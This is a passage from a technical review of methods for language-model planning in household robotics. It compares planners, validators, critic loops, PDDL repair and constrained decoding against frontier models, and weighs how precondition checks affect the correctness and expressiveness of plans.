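This study is an unusually direct comparison of re-prompting with planning, because the validator and the planner used the same rules. The feedback listed the unmet preconditions and goals, but GPT-4 often kept repeating the same plan. The planner failed only when GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal. However, the study seems to have judged plans by the same corrected rules that the planner used, so a planner with the right goal could hardly fail. The experiments also date from May 2023, and a newer model would probably make better use of the feedback.

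The planner's plans could be strange. In one, the robot put a knife it didn't need on a toaster, which the rules allowed but GPT-4 would rarely have proposed. When instructions specified an order, such as bringing a fork before a plate, GPT-4's plans always followed it, even when they couldn't run. The planner would have needed extra facts in the action model to represent that order.

### Sending whole plans to outside critics

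*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues against using the language model only to translate problems into a planner's language, because the system can then solve only problems that this language can express. In the paper's LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes a complete plan and a set of critics tests it. The aim is to keep the model's ability to propose things that nobody has formalized.

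Hard critics test whether the plan is correct. One can be VAL, a program that runs a plan through a PDDL action model and checks every precondition and the goal. Others can check deadlines or a budget. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge style and preferences. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the language model revises its plan until all the hard critics accept it. The feedback may be a bare rejection, one error, a list of all the errors, or a suggested replacement for part of the plan.

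A step check covers much less than a check of the whole plan. If the model's plan is to walk to the fridge, open it and stop, every step passes. VAL would reject the plan because it doesn't meet the goal of having the milk on the table, and a soft critic might also flag that the user wouldn't want the fridge left open. Testing whole plans also lets the model change an early step that causes trouble only later, whereas CAPE keeps each step once it has passed. Any plan that LLM-Modulo accepts is valid under the hard critics' rules, but the system can find a valid plan only if the language model eventually proposes one.

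With VAL as the critic, LLM-Modulo solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in a logistics domain. It solved only about 10% of problems in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for actions and objects, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best earlier method using GPT-3.5 had solved 0.7% of the tasks. Ten rounds of criticism raised success about sixfold, which would still be only around 4%.

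Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a planner can use orders of magnitude less computation on problems it can solve. Their case for using critics to check plans is strongest where no single program can represent the whole problem. They compare their framework to planning a space mission, where several specialists each confirm that they have no objection to a plan.

### Whether a model can check its own plan

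The framework relies on outside critics because Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can't reliably verify plans. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but they say this would make a model a better critic than planner only if it worked through the problem. If it instead produces something similar to text it has seen, the difficulty of the problem doesn't determine how well it does, and there's no reason to expect its criticism to be right.

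Their evidence included experiments in which GPT-4 had to color the points of a graph so that connected points had different colors. It was no better at checking colorings than at producing them. Asking it to criticize and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct coloring and ended with a wrong one.

Newer models have weakened this argument considerably. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to classify plans as valid or invalid. GPT-4o was right 80.37% of the time and GPT-5 99.59%. They also had each model translate the problem and plan into formal notation for a model checker, a program that tests whether a system satisfies a logical property. With this method, accuracy fell to 95.89% for GPT-5 and 52.06% for GPT-4o, even after they excluded cases with no usable verdict,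 which made up 6.87% of GPT-5's cases and more than a third of GPT-4o's.

GPT-5's direct judgments aren't guaranteed to be correct, and the test didn't require it to explain what was wrong with an invalid plan, which a critic in LLM-Modulo would need to do. But the formal method loses much of its advantage when a language model writes the formal description. The model checker can prove only that the plan works in that description, and some of GPT-5's translations passed without fully matching the original plan.

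### When the planner and the simulator disagree

The main evidence against relying on a planner comes from the Meta-Ctrl study. Yidou-Weng and colleagues gave Fast Downward the benchmark's own complete domain file, which contains more information than the rules they wrote for their own system. It found a plan for nearly every problem, but many of those plans failed in the environment that scored them:

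| Search method | VirtualHome, task success | VirtualHome, executable | BEHAVIOR, task success | BEHAVIOR, executable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward, benchmark's domain file | 47.2% | 84.6% | 13% | 37% |
| Simple search, Meta-Ctrl's rules | 83.8% | 93.1% | 31% | 77% |

Yidou-Weng and colleagues attribute the failures to the planner's action model or goal language not fully capturing the environment. Judging by the figures, the main cause seems to differ between the two simulators. In VirtualHome, more than a third of the plans ran to the end without completing the task, so the goals were probably the larger problem. Some VirtualHome tasks require the character to perform certain actions in order, but an ordinary PDDL goal describes only the final state, so a planner may leave those actions out. In BEHAVIOR, most of the plans could not run at all, which suggests that preconditions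 and effects were wrong or missing.

A simpler search did much better with different rules, so this result isn't evidence that search itself works badly. Those rules had an advantage, because Yidou-Weng and colleagues had adapted them to the benchmark, for example by leaving out actions that VirtualHome can't execute. The result does show how much the 95% and 100% in Guan and colleagues' study depend on the right action model. GPT-4o completed 71.5% of the VirtualHome tasks and 47% of the BEHAVIOR tasks without a planner, so planning with an inaccurate domain file can work worse than planning without one.

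A planner also gives no warning when its rules are wrong. It returns a plan that is valid under those rules, and the error appears only when a step fails or the task remains unfinished. Someone then has to correct the domain file, or the planner will repeat the mistake.

### Repairing the problem file with planner feedback

Errors in the problem file are easier to handle because the planner can often help locate them. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-prompt the language model to correct this file instead of the plan. A validator first checks the syntax, and Fast Downward then looks for a plan. If either step fails, the system turns the error report into an instruction to make a small change, and the language model revises the file, up to five times.

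In one example, a truck has to deliver a package. The model's file correctly lists the package, the truck, the starting place and the destination, but omits the road between two locations. The syntax is valid, but the truck can't move, so no plan exists. The feedback identifies the missing connection, and the model adds that one fact.

The repairs contributed much less than training did. Jiang and colleagues first trained small models on pairs of descriptions and problem files. The table gives the share of syntactically valid files for which Fast Downward found a plan:

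| Model | Untrained | Trained | Trained, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

For gpt-oss-20B, the repairs only made up for the damage from training. For Llama, slightly fewer files had valid syntax with repair, so by these definitions the share of all requests that led to a plan stayed at about 69%.

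A planner can find a plan even when the file misdescribes the user's problem. For example, adding a road to the file makes the delivery possible whether or not the road exists. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared the resulting plans with plans for the correct files. For Llama, agreement rose from 80.1% to 81.2% with repair, so the repairs don't appear to have produced many solvable but wrong problems.

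Jiang and colleagues also compared the trained Llama model and planner with larger models that wrote plans directly. The combination solved 78.0% of the logistics tasks, while Claude 4.6 solved 56.1% and GPT-5.2 solved 42.3%. On air-travel tasks the gap was small, with the combination solving 99.0% and Claude 97.9%. As they point out, the larger models had no planner, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well each model translates. Their benchmark also makes translation unusually easy, because a program generated each description from the correct problem file and included all of its objects and starting facts. A person asking for milk would leave out some of those facts, such as the fridge being closed.

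When a complete description is available, translation seems to work better than direct planning as problems grow. *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* (2026) found that some models writing input for a solver stayed perfectly accurate on Blocksworld problems with up to 10¹⁶⁵ possible states. Smaller models became less accurate on complex problems, but dividing the translation into parts helped.

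### Using the model to build the planner

*Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models should do most of their work before any request arrives. A system that asks a model for every plan reuses none of the computation from earlier requests. If the model instead writes a planner for a family of tasks, people can test the planner, correct it and run it many times without calling the model again.

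They describe three kinds of program that a model could write. The first is search code, which lists the states that can follow the current one, recognizes the goal, and may estimate the distance to it. The second is a PDDL action model for an existing planner, as in Guan and colleagues' study. The third is a policy, a program that carries out a whole type of task directly. They count ProgPrompt as a policy, although it writes a new program for each task.

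For household robots, the case for a planner is strongest when the setting rarely changes. A corrected rule for taking things out of containers would work for milk, juice and leftovers, and the planner could apply it thousands of times with little extra work. A planner saves less work when every home has unfamiliar appliances, because someone has to extend and test the rules again.

According to Katz and colleagues, most current systems use VAL only to check syntax, and few look for missing preconditions or unintended side effects. These were the main kind of error in GPT-4's action models. The conference version of the paper adds that repair systems usually check whether a revised model is valid and solvable but don't compare it with the previous version, so a revision can fix one rule and break another without being detected. Katz and colleagues recommend searching among several candidate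 models and allowing a return to an earlier one.

PDDL also has trouble with information the agent doesn't have yet. Katz and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to send a payment to all of a user's friends before it knows how many there are. A robot asked to bring every cup to the sink faces the same problem if it hasn't looked in all the cupboards. They consider policy code better suited to such cases, because a program can look, act on what it finds and repeat. When ordering the steps requires search, they suggest using policies for the routine parts of the task and a planner for the rest.

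## The case for relying on a more capable model

Every method so far needs someone to write down the rules of the environment or train a substitute for them. A capable model may not need either. On this view, preconditions are mostly common sense, and a model trained on enough text about kitchens should learn that a fridge has to be open before milk can come out of it. Each generation of models should violate fewer preconditions, until a checker with imperfect rules causes more errors than it prevents.

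Whether relying on a more capable model is right depends on how often strong models still violate preconditions, how much a rare violation matters on a physical robot, and whether robots will keep using small models. Most of the evidence concerns how often violations occur.

### Frontier models against the best planners

The strongest support comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which tested models on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The study used 45 newly generated tasks per domain so that models could not have memorized the answers. The tasks include stacking up to 477 blocks, running an elevator, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Each model received the complete PDDL rules, the task, two worked examples from other domains and a short checklist. It had one attempt per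 task, without tools, and VAL checked the plan. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per task.

A second version of the test replaced all the names with random strings. This makes no difference to a planner, but it removed hints such as the action name "drive", which suggests a truck.

| System | Solved, normal names (of 360) | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
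| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 plans far better than GPT-4.1, and Corrêa and colleagues think this is probably because it was trained to reason before it answers. One of its valid plans, for an elevator problem, had 1,729 steps, and a model that often overlooked preconditions could not have written it.

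The results with random names complicate the argument from common sense. Common sense can't help with an action whose name is a random string, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks with such names. It sometimes recognized a familiar puzzle from its structure, but in the four domains where it never did, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total. Its success seems to come mainly from applying rules it has just read. This is encouraging for homes with unusual appliances, but somebody still has to write the rules, and a program can then check a plan against them with very little computation.

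The best model also failed on 115 tasks. Its results ranged from all 45 tasks solved in one domain to 15 of 45 in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where LAMA solved 21. Corrêa and colleagues don't say how many failed plans violated a precondition and how many ran but didn't reach the goal. A planner that fails normally returns nothing, but a model can return an invalid plan that looks valid, and the study needed VAL to tell the difference. The planners often needed only seconds on a single processor core, while the models ran on large clusters.

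### Training a model to do the check itself

A small model can also learn to check preconditions. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) introduced PDDL-Instruct, which trains a model in two phases. The model first trains on correct and incorrect plans, with explanations of why each action's preconditions hold or fail. It then writes its own plans, giving the state before and after each action. VAL checks every step, and the training program uses the results to adjust the model, for up to 15 rounds.

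The model gets no feedback at test time. On 100 tasks per domain, Llama 3 8B improved from 28% to 94% in Blocksworld, from 11% to 79% in logistics, and from 1% to 64% in the version of Blocksworld with misleading names. Training with VAL's specific reasons beat training with only "valid" or "invalid" by 5, 7 and 15 percentage points respectively. Explaining why a plan failed therefore seems to help more in training than it did in CAPE's prompts, where it had little effect on how many plans could run.

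These are large gains for a small model, but more than a third of its plans still failed when the names were misleading. The training also left out rules whose effects depend on conditions, and the test domains are much simpler than a home. Verma and colleagues hope that models will eventually rely less on outside verifiers. For now, they suggest combining their model with LLM-Modulo, where it should need fewer rounds of criticism. Their method also still requires an action model, because VAL needs one to provide feedback during training.

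### Household tasks and model size

If stronger models need less checking, a check should help less as models grow. Bui and colleagues tested this by running SAGE with and without its checker on 305 VirtualHome tasks from the Embodied Agent Interface, three times each, and the benchmark scored the plans by its own rules. The checker raised executability by 3.7 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by 1.5 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. It didn't change correctness for any of them.

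The drop fits the view that a capable model is better off without the check. Bui and colleagues describe it as saturation, meaning the larger model had few violations left to remove. Saturation would explain a gain of zero, but not a loss. The loss could be chance, or the checker may have rejected good steps, since its rules were written for AI2-THOR and the researchers did not adapt them to VirtualHome. The checker still reduced redundant steps for every model, and did so most for the strongest.

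Other results from the same study show no clear trend with model size. On tasks that combine several goals, SAGE covered more of the required objects than the best rival planner. Its lead was largest with the three-billion-parameter model (0.229), but the next largest was with the 14-billion-parameter model (0.119). These figures compare whole planners, so the checker accounts for only part of the lead. The results also provide little evidence about frontier models, since 14 billion parameters is small by current standards.

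Albinhassan and colleagues tested a stronger model without giving it any rules. Their "direct" agents saw one camera image at a time, chose an action, and learned whether it had worked. They had to infer preconditions and effects themselves, which is much closer to the situation that the argument from common sense is about. Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.0% of the VirtualHome tasks but only 50.8% of those in ALFWorld. With more time to reason, it averaged 87.2% in VirtualHome and 55.0% in ALFWorld over three runs.

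The table shows how the ALFWorld episodes ended.

| Direct agent | Completed the task | Stopped after repeated failed actions | Otherwise missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.5% | 64.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.0% | 40.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.9% | 14.9% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, more reasoning | 55.0% | 12.9% | 32.1% |

Larger Qwen models were much less likely to get stuck on actions that didn't work. Most of their remaining failures were of other kinds, such as running out of steps or declaring the task finished too soon. Checking preconditions would not directly prevent those failures, although it could save some wasted steps.

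The 27B model got stuck less often than the 4B model, but about three quarters of ALFWorld episodes included at least one failed action with either model (75.4% and 73.9%, respectively). The larger model was mainly better at recovering. In VirtualHome, the share of episodes with a failed action fell with model size, from 64.5% to 29.0%. Some failures occurred because the agent had misidentified an object or couldn't reach it from where it stood, so the share caused by unmet preconditions is unknown.

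In the same study, the 4B model with a mask and a search completed 90.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, far more than Gemini 3 Flash. In VirtualHome, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The ALFWorld result is good evidence that a small model with rules can beat a much stronger one without them, but it doesn't tell us whether Gemini needs a check. The small model also had a formal goal, a search and a separate phase for exploring the home, and Gemini was never tested with any of these.

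### Agents that act without looking

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026), Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues report the most critical recent results. They wrote 50 tasks, from stacking blocks to assigning hospital beds, and described each in plain English, including what every action requires. They checked the results against a hidden PDDL model. In one version, the language model wrote a complete plan. In the other, it acted step by step and could request the current state at any time, but the first violated precondition ended the episode.

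When agents acted step by step, the best result fell from 77.5% of solvable tasks to 40%. This should have been at least as easy, since an agent could write the whole plan first and then carry it out. Violated preconditions ended 84% of the failed episodes. The agents asked for the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. Using a second call to the same model to review each action in advance hardly changed the rate of violations.

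Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that the model shouldn't decide whether to monitor its actions, and that a validator should intercept inapplicable ones. They haven't tested whether the agents would recover after an action is intercepted.

Their evidence is convincing for the models they tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite). They deliberately chose models without special training in reasoning, because the prompting methods under test were designed for such models. All four therefore lack the kind of training that Corrêa and colleagues credit for GPT-5's progress. The study shows that models can ignore preconditions they have just read, but it doesn't establish whether the strongest models of late 2026 still do.

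### The strongest models on robots

More capable language models can now operate robots in addition to writing plans for them. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. For each task, the model had five practice episodes, then attempted ten new scenes with the notes and code it had kept. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. However, the models tested put a total of only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and they got no laundry into the washing machine.

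Progress has been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among the robot-control systems it tracks. Across five benchmarks, the best system now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks, compared with 25% of the tasks three months earlier. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% over 16 tasks on a physical two-armed robot, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier.

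These scores measure planning and physical control together. "Put the dish in the rack" involves few steps that could come in the wrong order, so the models' trouble with dishes probably comes more from handling them than from violating preconditions. If so, checking each step's preconditions would not have raised the scores much. But the scores also don't show that the models have stopped violating preconditions.

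Direct control also raises a problem for step checks, regardless of how often models make mistakes, because a step check needs named actions. In Toropov (2026), *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a test by a data company, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it controlled a two-armed robot's movements directly. It succeeded only 25% of the time, on an easier test, when it had to choose from a list of predefined motions. If strong models work better without a fixed list of actions, a program may have no named action, such as "grab milk", to check.

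Other arrangements still have a level at which a check would make sense. Anthropic found in earlier tests that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Google DeepMind also divides the work in its pilot with Gemini Robotics 2.5 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), with one model tracking the overall task and another moving the arms and hands. According to 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), this pair sorted car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, though Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. A program could still check the steps that the first model chooses.

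### What a rare violation costs

Even rare errors add up over a long task. If each step has a 1% chance of violating a precondition, independently of the others, a 30-step plan has a 74% chance of running without a violation, and a 100-step plan has a 37% chance. Lowering the chance of a violation to 0.1% per step raises these figures to 97% and 90%. In practice, violations tend to cluster in the same plans, so the share of plans without any would be higher than these figures.

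In a simulator, an action whose preconditions aren't met usually produces an error message and changes nothing. A robot that reaches for milk through a closed fridge door may waste a few seconds, or it may hit the door. The MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* says that language models may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most in high-stakes work, but predicts that such limits will be overcome.

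A check has costs too, because its rules will sometimes reject a good step. Let *v* be the share of steps on which it prevents a real violation, and *H* the average harm of such a violation. Let *f* be the share of steps that it rejects wrongly, and *R* the cost of each wrong rejection. The check is worth having if

*v* · *H* > *f* · *R*.

A better model lowers the violation rate, *v*, while the rate of wrong rejections, *f*, depends largely on the check's rules. Suppose that *v* is 0.1%, *f* is 1%, and each wrong rejection adds a five-second delay while the model rewrites the step. The check then saves time only if recovering from an average violation takes more than 50 seconds. Recovery could plausibly take that long if the robot knocks over a glass, but not if it only has to withdraw its hand and try again. A developer could therefore keep the check for actions whose failures take a long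 time to fix and drop it for the rest.

### Small models on the robot

Relying on a more capable model is possible only if the robot can use one. Bui and colleagues point out that a large model in the cloud may be unavailable, too expensive or forbidden. They ran models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a computer small enough to fit on a robot, and the largest needed 27 gigabytes of memory and 48 watts of power. Toropov reports that each episode with GPT-6 Astra cost about $5, and that the robot's setup had to be adjusted for the model's delays.

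Prices and delays will probably fall, and small models are improving. But for now, a small model gains a lot from outside rules, as Meta-Ctrl's results with Llama 3 8B also showed. The Chinese business outlet 虎嗅网 reports in *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) that most experts at IROS 2026, a robotics conference, expected general-purpose and specialized robot models to divide the work. The article lists delay and cost among GPT-6 Astra's weaknesses, and adds that the model may not notice when the environment departs from the expected state.

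### A test that could settle the dispute

None of these studies tests the same frontier model on household tasks both with and without a check. Bui and colleagues make that comparison only for small models. Corrêa and colleagues use strong models and unfamiliar names, but never return a failed plan to the model for repair.

A better test would use long tasks with unfamiliar rules, such as a cupboard that opens only when the drawer below it is shut, so that knowledge of ordinary kitchens would be of little use. The versions with and without the check should receive the same description of the rules, the same camera images and the same number of attempts. Neither should get a formal goal, because a goal can improve plans for reasons unrelated to preconditions. Researchers should count violations and wrongly rejected steps as well as completed tasks. If the unchecked model rarely violated a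 precondition even after 50 or 100 steps, the case for a routine check would be weak. If violations became common under the unfamiliar rules, stronger models would still need a check in homes and workplaces that have their own rules.

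## What checking does to the quality and range of plans

When a check rejects a good step, the replacement may be worse. A model that has to choose from a fixed list of steps may also be unable to express its best plan. Checking might therefore make plans more executable but less correct, and reduce a system's expressiveness, the range of plans it can produce. This concern dates to 2022, when Huang and colleagues found that using a program to make GPT-3's plans executable also made them less correct.

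### Replacing each step with the nearest allowed one

Huang and colleagues tested 88 household tasks in all seven VirtualHome scenes and set aside 204 others as examples. Ten people read each plan and judged whether its steps could complete the task "in any reasonable scenario".

At first, the models wrote their plans in free text. In a second version, a program replaced each step with the one closest in meaning among the 47,522 steps the simulator allows, using the kind of matching that CAPE later adopted. The program added the replacement to the prompt before the model wrote its next step, so the model could take the change into account. It also chose the example in the prompt by finding which of 204 example tasks was most similar to the current task, instead of using the same example every time.

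| Plans by | Executable | Correct | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 70.05% | 9.66 |
| GPT-3 175B, free text | 7.79% | 77.86% | 9.72 |
| GPT-3 175B, matched steps | 73.05% | 66.13% | 7.36 |
| Codex 12B, free text | 18.07% | 64.87% | 7.22 |
| Codex 12B, matched steps | 78.57% | 54.88% | 7.13 |

This method matches vocabulary but does not test preconditions. VirtualHome tested those only afterwards, when the researchers measured executability. The study is therefore evidence about restricting a model's vocabulary, and only indirect evidence about checking steps.

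When Huang and colleagues read the matched plans, they found two main sources of error. The matching often failed on compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which no single allowed step covers. Plans also ended too early, since the program stopped when no allowed step was close enough to what the model had written or when more than half of the model's attempts at a next step were empty. Plans ended early partly because VirtualHome lacks some of the actions the tasks need.

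Early stopping can't explain the whole loss, though. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, wrote plans of almost the same length in both versions, and its correctness still fell by ten percentage points.

The missing actions also limited the human-written plans, because people built them in a graphical editor that offered only allowed actions. Some of these plans were also careless. One person's plan for brushing teeth ends with the character holding a toothbrush, although another person found the allowed step "wash teeth". A plan for styling hair consists mostly of washing and squeezing a towel.

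The human plans are a fairer comparison for GPT-3's matched plans than its free text, because both the human and matched plans had to use VirtualHome's vocabulary. The matched plans scored within four points of the human plans, so much of the drop from the free text's 77.86% may come from the limits of the simulator rather than from the matching.

### How much correctness GPT-3 lost

The drop of almost 12 percentage points in GPT-3's correctness score could be partly chance, because the raters disagreed enough to give the two scores standard errors of 6.4 and 8.4 points. The similar drop for Codex makes it less likely that chance explains all of it.

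Matching raised the share of usable plans at least fivefold, even though average correctness fell. A robot needs plans that are both executable and correct. With free text, at most 7.79% of GPT-3's plans were both, because only that many could run. With matched steps, at least 39% must have been both, because the percentages of executable and correct plans add up to 139%. The raters gave full credit to free-text plans that VirtualHome could not carry out. For example, a plan for dirty dishes says "wash dishes", "dry dishes" and "put dishes away", but VirtualHome has no action for drying.

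One comparison in the same study shows no trade-off. Huang and colleagues trained a smaller, 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on human-written plans for the example tasks. Executability rose from 25.87% to 66.07% and correctness from 49.44% to 64.92%. The training taught the model both what a complete plan looks like and which steps VirtualHome allows, so the improvement can't be attributed to vocabulary alone. But the result shows that a model can learn to keep to an environment's vocabulary without its plans getting worse.

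### When the environment lacks the action

A plan can lose correctness in four ways, which have different remedies. In the simplest case, the environment lacks an action the plan needs. If asked to order a pizza, a language model might tell the agent to find a pizza shop online and check out. But according to Huang and colleagues, the closest people could get in VirtualHome was to walk to a computer, switch it on and type on the keyboard.

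No check or repair can restore the missing checkout step. Someone has to add it to the environment or give the robot a new skill. This loss affects every system that works in the environment, so it shouldn't count against checking in particular.

### When matching changes the meaning

A system can also replace a good step with an allowed one that means something else. GPT-3's free-text plan for brushing teeth puts toothpaste on the toothbrush and the toothbrush in the mouth. In the version matched to allowed actions, the character finds the toothbrush, turns to it, points at it and washes it, but never brushes their teeth.

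A better matching rule can reduce this loss. When Raman and colleagues changed how CAPE weighs a sentence's likelihood against its similarity to an allowed action, but kept the error messages the same, correctness rose by about six percentage points. Constrained decoding avoids the translation because the model writes only allowed steps.

Matching can also remove details that don't matter. GPT-3's free-text plan for going to sleep includes putting on pajamas and slippers. The matched plan omits these steps, which makes it less expressive, but it still accomplishes the task. Huang and colleagues measure expressiveness by the average number of steps, so a low score could mean either that plans leave out unneeded details or that they stop halfway.

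### When a rule forbids a workable step

A step check can reject a step that would have worked. Yidou-Weng and colleagues ran Meta-Ctrl's rules for BEHAVIOR on the benchmark's reference plans, without a language model. The rules rejected 17 of the 100 plans, each because of a single action.

Some of these rejections come from a rule that buckets, baskets and bins have no lid and so can't be opened. Some reference plans open buckets and baskets anyway, and the simulator accepts this. The researchers knew about the conflict and kept the rule because it describes real buckets correctly. The rule is a mistake only if the checker is meant to describe the simulator rather than the world.

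The rejections explain only part of Meta-Ctrl's low success on BEHAVIOR. Llama 3 8B failed 66 of the 100 tasks with these rules. Even if each of the 17 rejections had caused a failure, the other 49 failures would need a different explanation, such as the object information missing from the prompts.

Forbidding steps can even improve plans. Another Meta-Ctrl rule lets the model open an object only if the task gives a reason to, such as having to put something inside it. This excludes many actions that would work, but few that would help with the task. When the rule was removed, seven plans that had succeeded with it failed, and none that had failed with it succeeded.

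A wrong rejection does less harm when there is another way to complete the task. A person carrying milk can push the fridge door shut with an elbow, while a robot using BEHAVIOR's ready-made actions has to put the milk down first, which adds a step or two. But if a rule forbids the only action that could complete the task, the model can't repair the plan no matter how often it tries.

### When feasible steps achieve nothing

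A system may also produce steps that it can carry out but that don't accomplish the task. GPT-2, a much weaker model than GPT-3, is the extreme case. Its largest version produced executable plans 39.40% of the time, five times as often as GPT-3 with free text, but only 29.25% of its plans were correct. It often copied the example plan from the prompt, which was sure to run, regardless of the task.

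A plan that stops early also has fewer chances to break a rule. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), plans from Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, averaged 16.69 actions, compared with 39.56 for Fast Downward. A relatively high share of Claude's actions could run, but it solved only 41.94% of the problems.

Bui and colleagues used the same rules in two ways. Their system, SAGE, sends rejected steps back to the model, while a SayCan-style planner they built uses SAGE's checker to filter out infeasible actions. The filtering planner's plans followed all the rules but left out much of the task. This planner and LLM+P touched between 61% and 77% of the objects that the tasks involved, compared with 87% to 88% for SAGE. SAGE also splits tasks into sub-goals and looks up example plans, so repair may account for only part of the difference. The result still fits Raman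 and colleagues' explanation that filtering "funnels" a planner toward actions that are feasible but don't help.

### Executability and correctness can come apart

Two systems can write equally executable plans but differ greatly in how many tasks they complete. On BEHAVIOR, Yidou-Weng and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B using Meta-Ctrl with unconstrained Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far stronger model. For each model, 89% of plans were executable, but Llama's plans completed 34% of the tasks and Claude's 84%. With Meta-Ctrl, the smaller model followed the rules as well as the larger one but was still worse at working out what the task required.

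A plan can also meet some or all of its goal even if some of its steps can't be executed. In an example from *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026), a robot has to put a candle in a gift basket but never opens the basket. The checking program records the violated precondition and continues, so the plan can still satisfy part of the goal. On the VirtualHome tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 completed slightly more tasks (87.9%) than it wrote executable plans for (86.2%), presumably because a plan can reach its goal before a later step fails.

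A check can improve correctness only where infeasible steps cause the failures. In *NSDL* (2026), on planning for teams of robots, 289 of 560 plans on one benchmark were correct. Another 109 contained an infeasible step, and about half of these involved taking something from a closed cabinet without opening it. A further 143 ran but did not reach the goal. If a perfect check had turned every infeasible plan into a correct one, success would have risen from 52% to 71%, but those 143 plans would still have failed.

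### Whether later systems show the same trade-off

Most later systems have raised executability without losing correctness. CAPE improved both over its baseline, Huang and colleagues' method. Part of the gain in correctness comes from the rating method, because raters who see a plan only up to its first failure see more steps to approve when more of it can run. Huang and colleagues showed raters the whole plan, which favored free text. The two studies' findings on how much correctness is lost by raising executability therefore conflict less than they appear to.

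CAPE's plans also became longer, unlike the matched plans in the earlier study. In VirtualHome, the baseline's plans averaged 7.21 steps, and those of CAPE's most correct variant averaged 9.35. On the one-armed robot, the average rose from 2.40 steps to 11.30. Longer plans would be expected if the model adds the missing steps instead of ending the plan early, although some of the extra steps may be unnecessary.

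On the Embodied Agent Interface, SAGE's checker shortened plans by removing redundant steps, without changing their correctness. Bui and colleagues had two people, one of them an author, rate 72 items from AI2-THOR without knowing which system had produced them. The raters judged that SAGE accomplished the task 53% of the time, compared with 40% for a planner that writes its plan in one go. The researchers used human raters because their automatic measures of success didn't work; one program accepted only 8% of the reference plans.

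Task success has improved most when constraints were combined with look-ahead or search. Part of this improvement comes from the formal goal, but the results still show that a strict rule doesn't have to make plans worse.

### Why a mask can leave good plans intact and still mislead

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, explain mathematically when a mask can do harm. Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that the model would write an answer *y* without constraints, and let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask permits at position *t*. If the constraint allows *y*, the model writes it under the mask with probability

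*P*_C(*y*) = *P*(*y*) / (*Z*₁ · *Z*₂ · … · *Z*_T).

No *Z*ₜ is greater than 1, so dividing the probability of a correct plan *y* by them can't lower it. If the rules exclude *y*, its probability is zero. When a task has several correct plans, the same argument applies to each. When a model samples its plans under a mask, its success rate can therefore fall only if the rules exclude correct plans.

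Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models on mathematics problems and letter puzzles. They found that constrained models did at least as well as unconstrained ones when the prompt and output format were the same. They also found that most of the apparent harm from constraints in earlier work came from comparing results across different prompts or formats.

Their argument may help explain why enforcing a grammar alone reduced Llama 3 8B's success on VirtualHome from 21.3% to 1.4%. If the model always takes the most likely token, enforcing the grammar should not change a correct plan that already fits it. The grammar therefore probably excluded the form in which Llama wrote its correct plans, perhaps because they began with a sentence of explanation. With that sentence blocked, the model would then have taken the shortest route to a well-formed answer.

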